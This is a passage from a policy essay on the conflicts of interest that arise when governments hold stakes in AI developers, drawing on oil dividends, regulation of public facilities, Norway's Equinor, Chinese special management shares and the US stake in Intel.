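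Voters would also have an incentive to oppose safety rules that reduced their payments. A rule that cut the value of Sanders's fund by 20% would cut everyone's payment by about $200 a year. In 2016, Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, roughly halved the state's oil dividend to help close a budget gap. He became deeply unpopular and abandoned his re-election campaign two years later.

There is evidence that regulators go easier on the state's own operations. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) found that public facilities broke American clean air and drinking water laws more often than private ones and were less likely to be punished. Revenue alone can cause a similar problem. Until 2010, one American agency both collected royalties from offshore oil and inspected the rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers that year, the government split the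 agency up, and an official commission found that revenue had taken priority over safety.

Norway's experience with state ownership is mixed. Bug's *Država kao dioničar*, a Croatian article, reports that the state owns 67% of the oil company Equinor but keeps ownership separate from regulation. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its action on climate change. Both can be right, because a separate agency can protect rig inspectors from pressure but can't stop the government as a whole from wanting the oil income.

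In China, state-backed investors hold small "special management shares" in internet companies. In 2021, one such investor bought 1% of a major Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. That stake gives the Chinese state more say in the subsidiary than the American government gets from its 9.9% stake in Intel. Officials seem to want these shares mainly to influence what platforms show people, and there is little public evidence that they have used the shares to make an AI system safer.

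A government stake can also weaken existing rules. According to Lawfare, when the US government took its shares in Intel, it paid out grants early and released the company from many of its promises to build factories in America. The reported talks about a 5% stake in OpenAI raise a similar concern because they came around the time the White House was asking the company to limit GPT-5.6. Nothing shows that the two were connected. But a developer that needs an official's goodwill has a reason to offer shares, and once the government accepts them, competitors that offered nothing may wonder whether it will treat them equally.

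Kalash wants governments to hold any stake through a separate fund with limited voting rights and strong barriers between its managers and the regulators. This is a sensible way to share profits and suits a small non-voting stake, but it can't work for a golden share, whose purpose is to let officials intervene.

A publicly run developer would need an outside regulator even more than a private one does. The Energy Department and its predecessors largely regulated their own nuclear weapons plants, in secret and without any profit motive. The government now expects to spend hundreds of billions of dollars cleaning up those sites.
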